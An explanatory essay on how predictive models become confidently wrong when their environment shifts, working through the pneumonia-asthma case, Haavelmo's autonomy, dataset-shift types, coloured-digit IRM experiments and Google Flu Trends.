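# How a system that predicts well without understanding causes can become confidently wrong when its environment changes

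## Prediction, causation and what changes when the environment does

A predictive model is fitted to forecast later observations from earlier ones, regardless of what causes them. A causal model also describes what would happen if someone changed something from outside. Predictive models can be very accurate, and for many purposes they are enough. But they depend on past patterns continuing. When the environment changes, a predictive model can suddenly lose accuracy while its stated confidence stays the same, and for a while its forecasts may even be negatively correlated with what happens.

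In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life. The chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, but one day he wrings its neck.

The chicken had good evidence that it would be fed again. Laplace's rule puts the probability of another success, after n successes and no failures, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 feedings that is 101/102, or about 99%, and the figure is highest on the last morning. This is a reasonable estimate given the chicken's data. *On Induction*, the chapter where the chicken appears, makes the same point with swans: a man who has seen a great many white swans can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, and a black swan does not show that he reasoned badly. He would have reached a different probability if he had also known how much colour varies within animal species, as the chicken would have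 if it had known why the man kept chickens.

So its record supported only the limited claim that the man's arrival goes with food for as long as the present arrangement lasts. The record contained almost no evidence about how long that would be, because every morning in it came from the same regime, a period in which the relations between the variables stay the same. Laplace's rule assumes a fixed chance of success, so it in effect assumes that the regime never ends.

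Russell thought that science does not fully escape this difficulty. The rule "unsupported bodies fall" has exceptions in balloons and aeroplanes, while the laws of motion and gravitation account for both falling bodies and balloons. Those laws are safer to rely on than the crude rule, but we still expect them to hold tomorrow because they have held so far.

### Observing and intervening

Probability theory has a notation for the causal knowledge the chicken lacked. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention. The two probabilities can differ greatly, as a medical project from the mid-1990s shows.

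The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that one of the systems tested learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In a talk on the same study, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

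The figures in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Patients | Number | Sent to intensive care | Risk of death there | Risk of death at home | Observed risk overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | 1,000 | 960 | 5% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Suppose that within each row the doctors chose where to treat patients without considering how ill they were, so that the home figures would hold for anyone in the row. (Real doctors do consider this, which makes real data much harder to interpret.) Of the 1,000 patients with asthma, 48 die in intensive care and 12 at home, so P(death | asthma) is 6%, about half the figure for everyone else. But P(death | asthma, do(home care)) is 30%, two and a half times the figure for everyone else. If a hospital sent all these patients home because of the 6% figure, 300 of them would die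 instead of 60.

The intervention here changes the treatment, not the asthma. Looking at treatment alone shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Of the 8,140 patients who stayed at home, 984 (12.1%) died. If the hospital sent all 10,000 home, 1,380 (13.8%) would die. The rate in the records is lower because hardly any of the patients who stayed at home had asthma.

In the invented table, 40 patients with asthma stayed at home, so a careful analyst could find the 30% figure. If all 1,000 had gone to intensive care, the cell would be empty, and more records from the same hospitals would never fill it. Someone would have to know about the treatment from another source or run an experiment. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data.

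The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its datasets they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could see the weight responsible and change it, whereas nobody could tell what similar rules the neural networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues went back to records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, a newer and readable model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason there too.

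An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal any of this, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the model scores better on the test for having learned such patterns. He argues that the same model would work well for a health insurer but would need repair before it guided treatment. That seems right, because the insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they actually get. The harm remained hypothetical because the project never used the networks to make decisions about patients.

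### Relations that survive a change

Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, had already asked which relations can be relied on after something changes. His monograph is widely regarded as the founding document of modern econometrics, though Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, notes that economists have read it in very different ways. In one of Haavelmo's examples, someone drives a car on a flat, dry road and measures its top speed at each pressure on the throttle. The resulting relation may be accurate enough for driving at any chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes.

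A simplified model with two mechanisms shows why. Suppose the engine pulls with force F = a·p, where p is the pressure on the pedal, and air and road resist with force R = b·v, where v is the speed. (Real drag rises faster than this.) The car holds a steady speed when F equals R, which gives v = (a/b)·p. A driver who measures only speed and pedal pressure learns the ratio a/b, say 12 km/h per unit of pressure, but not a or b separately. If the car then drives onto sand and b doubles, the ratio falls to 6 km/h per unit and every entry in the driver's table is wrong, although the engine equation, F = a·p, still holds.

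Haavelmo stated this for any system of equations. Replacing one equation will in general change all the relations derived by solving the system together, while the remaining original equations still hold. He called a relation "autonomous", a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch, to the degree that it survives such changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous with respect to the car, unlike the throttle table. The derived relations fit the past data as well as the original equations do, so we cannot distinguish them by goodness of fit.

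A long record cannot establish that a relation is autonomous either, because it covers only the changes that happened to occur, and autonomy depends on whether the relation would hold under other changes that might occur. A thousand runs on a flat road give no information about how the car would perform on sand. Haavelmo also saw that data of this sort lead people to discard variables they will need later. The slope of a road has a large potential influence on a car's speed, but in tests on a flat road its factual influence is zero. An analyst who drops every variable that does not improve the fit will drop slope, and will then be unable to explain why the relation fails on a hill.

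There is no mechanical procedure for finding autonomous relations. Haavelmo called finding them an art that rests on intuition and factual knowledge, and he treated autonomy as a matter of degree, since any set of laws might follow from a deeper one. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher David Corfield suggests asking whether we know of a way to break a regularity. All the coins in my pocket may be silver, but I can add a copper one, whereas I cannot make a blue emerald. People are therefore right to be more confident in extending "all emeralds are green" to new cases.

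### Three kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system learned from and those it now faces. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using different names for the same kind of shift and the same name for different kinds. They proposed definitions based on what changes and what stays fixed. Here, x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome.

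In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), does not. Suppose a program that labels the sentiment of social media posts moves from one platform to another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes such a case, in which a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms but the mix of posts differs. The program can still do badly if the new platform has many posts of a kind that were rare in its training data.

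In prior probability shift, the outcome rates P(y) change but P(x | y) does not. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam but used on mail that is only 10% spam. Suppose a certain word occurs in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail in both settings. A message containing that word has an 80% chance of being spam in the training mail, but only a 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, chance in the real inbox. A filter that still gives 80% is now badly overconfident.

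In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs, P(y | x), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. Corfield gives an everyday example. Every leaf that someone looked at on a tree between May and July this year was green, but it is now November, so they should expect a different colour. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift. They consider the problem impossible to solve at present when the relation and the distribution of inputs change together.

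These categories can overlap. In the spam example, P(y | x) also changed, from 80% to 31%, even though the definition mentions only P(y) and P(x | y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often leaves unstated what happens to the distributions a definition omits. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the categories by causal direction. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the outcome, and prior probability shift for those where the outcome determines the inputs, as a disease determines its symptoms. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome can also become a change in the inputs if one measures more. Once the date is among the inputs, November leaves are a kind of leaf that the observer has not yet seen.

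People often cannot tell which shift they are facing, or whether a shift caused the problem. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a widely used sepsis-detection model because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that a changed mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. It also acknowledges that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a hospital when a large share of its patients are in danger.

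### Causal self-understanding

If a hospital had sent its asthma patients home on a model's advice, it would have caused a concept shift, because the same patients would have had a death rate five times higher. Someone would need to know something about both the model and pneumonia to foresee this.

"Causal self-understanding" describes this knowledge but is not an established technical term. It means that a system knows why its predictions have matched the outcomes and how its own outputs and actions affect the data it later sees. For the pneumonia model, this would mean knowing that the 6% depends on intensive care and that a low score sends the patient home. This knowledge doesn't require consciousness. A note in the software that ties the 6% to patients in intensive care would be a small piece of it. In the actual project, only the doctors and researchers had this understanding, which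 was enough because they checked the models before using them.

A weather model can ignore its own effect, because forecasting rain does not alter the weather. A bank's lending decisions, however, affect the data it learns from. It never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues note, those people are missing from the data on which it trains its next model. The problem is worse when a predictive model chooses actions, because its past actions then become inputs to its later predictions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) discusses one resulting error, auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model draws false conclusions about the world from its own actions, and argues that further training on the model's own outputs often corrects it. If so, a system can reduce this error without anyone writing a causal theory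 into it, although *Robust agents learn causal world models* offers a proof that agents that cope with a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

### Confidence and the kinds of error

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance and about 70% of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration depends on the environment as well as the forecaster. In the invented hospital, a forecast of 6% for every patient with asthma is perfectly calibrated under the old treatment policy. On the day the policy changes, that forecast becomes wrong by a factor of five, even though the model is the same.

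Log loss measures this failure. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better, and it penalizes confident errors most. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients with asthma a 6% chance of dying. Each death adds −ln 0.06, or 2.81, to the total loss, and each survival adds −ln 0.94, or 0.06. If six patients die, the average loss is 0.23. If the hospital sends everyone home and 30 die, the same forecasts average 0.89. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave every patient a 50% chance would average 0.69 in both cases, so the model goes from much better than that forecaster to worse.

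Quite different faults can lead to a bad score. The table shows the chance of rain that three forecasters gave for each of six invented days, when the actual chance was 50%.

| Day | Rain? | Noisy | Biased | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | Yes | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | Yes | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 60% | 80% |

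The noisy forecaster is right on four of the six days and misses once in each direction. Averaging several such forecasters would help, as long as their mistakes are independent. The biased forecaster leans towards rain every day, and its forecasts average 75% when it rained only half the time. But it always gives wet days a higher figure than dry ones, so subtracting 25 percentage points from each forecast puts all six on the correct side of 50%.

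Reversed predictions tend to be the opposite of the outcome over a period of time. For yes-or-no questions at even odds, this means an accuracy below one half, and here it is zero. The average forecast is 50%, the same as the share of wet days, so comparing averages alone would not reveal the error. The log loss does reveal it, at 1.61 compared with 0.69 for the noisy forecaster and 0.51 for the biased one. Russell's chicken does not belong in this column because it made one wrong forecast and had no chance to make another, whereas reversed predictions continue for a while and their harm can accumulate.

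*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the limiting case of a concept shift that produces this fault. Each probability p becomes 1 − p, so the old and new tasks directly conflict, and whatever a system learned from the old one makes it worse at the new one. Its forecasts still carry as much information as before, and anyone who knew of the reversal could invert them and be right just as often. But this correction requires someone to know that the relation has reversed, and to know again when it flips back.

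## A digit classifier whose colour cue reverses

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on images whose colour usually matched their label, then tested it on images whose colour usually didn't. They used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and labelled each image by whether its digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even someone who read every digit correctly would match only 75% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green, with the colour matching the label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

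Colour is a spurious cue here. It correlates with the label in the training data, but no stable mechanism connects the two, and repainting a digit would not change its label.

### The best predictor, worked by hand

The two training sets are the same size, so colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images. Shape and colour go wrong independently, so multiplying their rates gives the share of images with each combination of right and wrong cues. In the table, a cue is "right" if it suggests the correct label.

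| Shape | Colour | Share of training images | Share of test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% |

A predictor cannot tell from an image which cue is right, only whether the two agree. They agree in 67.5% of the training images, and both are right in 94.4% of those (63.75 out of 67.5). In the other 32.5%, where they disagree, colour is right 65.4% of the time. The best strategy is therefore always to follow colour, with 94% confidence when the shape agrees and 65% when it doesn't.

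The next table shows how this predictor does as colour becomes less reliable.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best pooled predictor, colour matches 85% (training) | 85% | 85% | 0.35 |
| Same predictor, colour matches 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Same predictor, colour matches 10% (test) | 10% | 74% | 1.38 |
| Shape alone, whatever colour does | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
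| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The predictor can do badly even if colour doesn't reverse. If colour became pure noise, the predictor would be right half the time while assigning 80% probability to its answers, and its log loss would be worse than a coin toss. This happens whenever the match rate is below about 66%.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to the same two cues and arrived at the same predictor. Its outputs on their scale from −1 to +1 are 0.8889 and 0.3077, which correspond to 94.4% and 65.4%. They also found that it is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal.

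Real networks came fairly close to this. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small neural network in the ordinary way, by minimising its average loss on the pooled images, and it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set. It could have gained the extra points in training by memorising some of the flipped labels. A predictor would get the same test score if it followed shape instead of colour on about one in nine of the conflicting images. A network trained on greyscale copies scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set.

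### Why accuracy collapses and confidence hardly moves

The predictor always gives the answer that colour indicates, so its accuracy equals the share of images in which colour is right. If that share suddenly falls from 85% to 10%, accuracy falls with it. Shape is as reliable as before, but the predictor gives it odds of only 3 to 1, compared with about 5.7 to 1 for colour, so a conflicting shape can lower the predictor's confidence but cannot change its answer. If colour had become less reliable gradually, accuracy would have declined gradually too.

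The classifier's confidence depends only on whether shape and colour agree. All four combinations of the two occur in the training data, so no test image looks unfamiliar, and the classifier assigns each one the same confidence as it would have before the reversal. Its average confidence falls by 11 points only because images whose cues conflict, which always got 65%, now make up 70% of the total. Even if colour never matched the label, the average would still be about 73%. Answers given with 94% confidence, when the cues agree, are now right a quarter of the time, and those given with 65% confidence are right less than 4% of the time.

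A similar problem arises with inputs that belong to none of the classes. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe classifiers trained on dogs that mostly stand on grass. Such a classifier may be very confident about a cat on grass and much less confident about a dog somewhere unusual. Part of the reason is that softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

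A large batch of images does contain a hint that something has changed, because shape and colour agree in only 30% of them, down from 67.5%. But the same fall would occur if colour still matched the label 85% of the time and shape matched it only 21% of the time, in which case the predictor would still be right 85% of the time. Without labels, nobody could tell these two situations apart.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts. One method compares a model's mean confidence on the new data and the old. On the coloured digits, it would register an 11-point fall in confidence when accuracy had fallen by 75 points.

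Held-out data from the old regime doesn't help either. If the researchers had set aside a random sample of the training images for testing, colour would match the label in 85% of those too, so the colour-following predictor would score 85% and a shape-only predictor 75%. A larger held-out set would only make people more confident in choosing the wrong predictor. The colour-follower would also pass a calibration check, since answers it gave with 94% confidence would be right 94% of the time.

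### Calibration under less contrived shifts

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. For the hand-worked predictor, this error is zero in training and 64 percentage points at test. Arjovsky and colleagues designed their test set to be hard, but other shifts can produce errors nearly as large. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on sketches.

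The correction method in the same paper often brings the error below 15%. However, it is meant for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input does not. The colour reversal changes that probability. When the two cues agree, the chance that both are right drops from 94% to 25%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that reweighting old data to resemble new data has the same limit, and also requires the old data to cover the new inputs.

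Temperature scaling, a simpler and very common correction, divides a model's scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite imagery, choosing the number on clean images and then adding heavy cloud. The calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Averaging several models helped somewhat, and a classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud, with similar accuracy. On the coloured digits, temperature scaling would change nothing, because the predictor is already calibrated on the images used to choose the number.

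The results for language models are more encouraging. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a calibration method on some languages and tested it on others. Its calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. However, the method's theoretical guarantee no longer applies once the data shift. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems and found that the improvement carried over to other kinds of question, though calibration there "remains challenging". *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models with more pretraining data tended to be both more accurate and better calibrated on shifted data.

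So overconfidence after a shift is common, and people can often reduce it. But none of these tests deliberately reversed a cue, and the corrections that worked relied on something staying the same.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooling the two training sets hides useful information. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in one set and 75% in the other, while shape's overall accuracy is the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data from different sources, which is standard practice, destroys this kind of information. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the sources apart as separate "environments" and looks for relations that hold in all of them. This training rule is close to Haavelmo's idea of autonomy.

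IRM splits a classifier into Φ, which turns the input into features, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Ordinary training chooses both to minimise average loss. IRM also requires that, given the features, the same w be the best choice in every environment. If the features include colour, no single w can meet this condition, because the best weight on colour is higher in the 90% set than in the 80% set. If the features include only shape, the same w is best in both.

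Checking that condition directly is expensive, since every environment needs its own search for the best w. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, w is a single number that multiplies the model's output, and they fix it at 1. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures whether making all the outputs slightly more or less extreme would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

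For the hand-worked colour-follower, the derivative is about −0.058 in the 90% set, where the predictor is underconfident, and +0.058 in the 80% set, where it is overconfident. Pooling the data cancels the two derivatives, but their squares sum to about 0.0067. A shape-only predictor has no penalty, but its loss, summed over the two sets, is 0.42 higher. So λ must exceed about 62 for the shape-only predictor to beat the colour-follower. The original experiment used a far higher value, which *Fishr* (2021) gives as roughly 91,257, found by a random search over 50 trials. Accuracy on held-out training images could not have guided that search, because it favours a penalty of zero.

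The network trained this way scored 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test set, where the colour cue is reversed. That was about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher on the test set than the network trained in the ordinary way. It did slightly worse than the greyscale network on both.

### Objections to the method

The theory behind IRM is much weaker than this result might suggest. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have one that varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than unstable features. With fewer, the unstable features can be combined so that the best weight on the combination is the same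 in every training environment. The combination then meets IRM's condition and lowers the loss, so IRM uses it rather than relying on the stable features alone.

The coloured digits are on the favourable side of that threshold, with two environments and one unstable cue. Photographs or medical records could have far more unstable features than there are environments available. Arjovsky and colleagues had already called the number of environments required by their linear theorem pessimistic, but they hoped that two would often be enough in practice.

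For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the stable features on nearly all the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from it. The penalty on this predictor shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows, so it looks almost perfect in training. If the unstable features reverse in a sufficiently distant environment, its accuracy is close to zero. They add that if the training environments covered enough possibilities to rule this out, ordinary training should do about as well as training with the penalty.

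Their proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. It also depends on the test inputs being far from the training inputs. The coloured digits don't meet that condition, because the reversal only changes how often each familiar combination occurs, and IRM did much better than ordinary training there. Still, the proof removes the guarantee that people would most want from the method, because passing the test in a few environments is little evidence of how a predictor will do in a very different one.

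Kamath and colleagues found that the simplified form of IRM can fail even with just two cues. In their two training environments, shape indicated the right label 90% of the time, while colour did so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. After they reversed colour, the average squared loss was 0.18 for the true invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for simplified IRM. The simplified method's penalty is too crude because it tests only whether multiplying every output by the same number would reduce the loss. In the 80% environment, the method's predictor is slightly overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they disagree, but these errors cancel in the test, so the penalty is zero.

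### Actors' names in film reviews

In a more recent test using text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones after inserting actors' names as a cue. They paired Morgan Freeman's name with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. This pairing held for every review in one training environment and for 85% of reviews in the other. They then tested each review in three versions.

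| Version of the review | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Name agrees with the review | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Name contradicts the review | 0.574 | 0.671 |

Ordinary training lost almost 30 points of accuracy when the association between name and review reversed, while IRM lost about 5. But IRM was noticeably less accurate on the untouched reviews, so whether it is worth using depends on how often the cue misleads. On these figures, ordinary training has the higher average accuracy as long as the name agrees with the review more than about 40% of the time. A weaker IRM penalty reduced accuracy on the untouched reviews by less, but it left most of the model's dependence on the names in place.

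The effect was larger when the cue was stronger. In another test, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted neutral words into Amazon book reviews. The words matched the label in 70% and 90% of reviews in training and in none at test. The score fell to 0.117 with ordinary training but was 0.672 with IRM. Across nine such combinations of dataset and cue, IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ordinary training on the reversed data and 2 to 12 points lower on familiar data.

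These are good results for IRM under conditions that suit it. The researchers built the environments so that the cue varied between them, and when they removed that variation, IRM behaved like ordinary training. They note that earlier studies using naturally occurring groups of text found little or no consistent benefit. They trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the experiment doesn't test Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection about more flexible models.

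### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over?

In most of the shifts that researchers have measured, models that score better on familiar data also tend to score better after the shift, although the coloured digits suggest that the opposite can happen. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy before and after a shift. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on rescaled axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For a collection of everyday photographs and a later reproduction of it, the fit had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.881 for wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

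The line predicts which models will do better than others after a shift, but even the better models may do poorly. Accuracy often fell substantially. The study also found exceptions to the line. In a tumour-detection task, models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently.

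Later work found cases where the line slopes the other way, so models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that this happens in real-world data. They warned that studies which pick models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones in these cases. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the effect can arise when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. More training data can then make matters worse, because it brings more wrong labels to memorise.

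With the coloured digits, test accuracy can fall as training accuracy rises, even without any memorising. Predictors could range from one that follows shape whenever the cues conflict to one that always follows colour. Across that range, training accuracy rises from 75% to 85% while test accuracy falls from 75% to 10%, a loss of 6.5 points at test for each point gained in training. In the shifts where Miller and colleagues found a clean linear relation, whatever made a model better on the old images mostly helped on the new ones too. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a reasonable way to choose a model for new photographs of the same sort of thing, but a poor one if the best models owe their lead to a cue that could reverse.

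## Google Flu Trends and two years of errors in one direction

Google Flu Trends, a website that estimated flu levels from people's searches, also did well on familiar data and then failed when conditions changed. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008. It badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Unlike the change in the coloured digits, the changes behind these failures weren't designed by researchers, and Google may have caused some of them itself.

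### How searches became an estimate

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The figures come from a network of medical practices and appear one to two weeks late. Flu Trends tried to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explain how they built Google Flu Trends. They took 50 million of the most common US search queries and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. Then they measured how closely each query, on its own, followed the CDC percentage in nine regions over 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007. This required no knowledge of flu. They ranked the queries by fit, added up the shares of the best ones, and found that the top 45 matched held-out weeks most closely. "High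 school basketball" was among the topics in the top 100 but outside the 45. "Oscar nominations" came 81st, and accuracy dropped steeply just after that point. Both interests peak during the flu season, so they fit the past data despite having no connection to flu.

A single equation turned the combined searches into an estimate:

logit(I) = a · logit(Q) + error

I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The researchers fitted one value of a for the whole country. If a were 1, doubling the odds of a flu search would double the estimated odds of a flu visit, whether the people searching were ill or had only watched the news.

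Ginsberg and colleagues tested the tool on 42 later weeks that they had kept out of the fitting, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures. This was a better test than a random sample of old weeks, because the tool had to predict a new season. But that season was ordinary, and the training data covered only four winters. The 1,152 data points, from nine regions over 128 weeks, were not independent, because the regions went through the same winters. The CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season, so nobody could check the summer estimates. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search more and push the estimates up.

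### The missed first wave of 2009

When a pandemic came a few months later, the estimates were too low. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of US doctor visits in the spring wave, while the Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, but the estimate for New York State never went above 1.4%. Nationally, Flu Trends picked up only about 3% of the illness above the normal level for the time of year.

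Researchers from Google and the CDC examined the searches to find out why the model had underestimated flu during the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported that 48% of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", while only 8% concerned the symptoms of flu itself. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked doctor visits closely, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well short. People may also search differently when they catch flu in summer. If people with mild illness were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks, visits would have risen without a matching rise in searches. The researchers could not determine how much each of these contributed.

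The two studies disagree about how closely the estimates followed the rises and falls in official visits. Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the first wave, while Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, which is an R² of about 0.08. Much of the gap probably comes from two weeks around the start of May, which Cook and colleagues left out because of the intense news coverage. Official visits jumped in those weeks, and a few extreme weeks can largely determine a correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so estimates that rose and fell by a tenth of the right amount could still correlate perfectly with the truth.

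Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, using data from the first wave. The new version used about 160 queries, and those about flu symptoms made up 69% of their total volume. It tracked the autumn wave well nationally, estimating a peak of 7.1% against the CDC's 7.7%.

### Too high for 100 weeks out of 108

The rebuilt model later erred in the other direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account of the failure, puts the estimate for that week at 10.56% of doctor visits, when the CDC figure was 4.52%.

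The error had also been large a year earlier, but it was easy to overlook. In the first week of 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. The gap was only about 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate was nearly 65% too high. Google measured its errors in percentage points, which makes a large relative error look small in a mild flu season.

The predictions were biased, but they generally rose and fell with actual flu levels. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 between the estimates and the national figures in the 2012–13 season, with a positive slope. The two briefly diverged near the peak, when the CDC figures fell from 6.07% to 4.33% between the weeks of 23 December and 6 January, while the estimates rose from 7.90% to 10.11%. Someone who saw only the estimates for those weeks would have thought the epidemic was still growing.

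### What could have inflated the estimates

If a is 1 in the model's equation, an estimate of 10.56% when the true figure is 4.52% means that flu searches were about two and a half times as common as they normally are at that level of illness. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such errors.

One explanation is that the model partly detected winter. Google selected the best matches from 50 million queries with only four winters to match, so some very likely fit by coincidence or because they followed the season. The evidence for this is better for 2009 than for 2011 to 2013. Google classified none of the original 45 queries as unrelated to flu, but many concerned bronchitis, antibiotics and other things that people search for in winter for several reasons. Such searches didn't rise enough to match flu when it arrived in spring. But winter came at the usual time in 2011 and 2012,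 so detecting winter doesn't obviously explain estimates that were too high by half or more.

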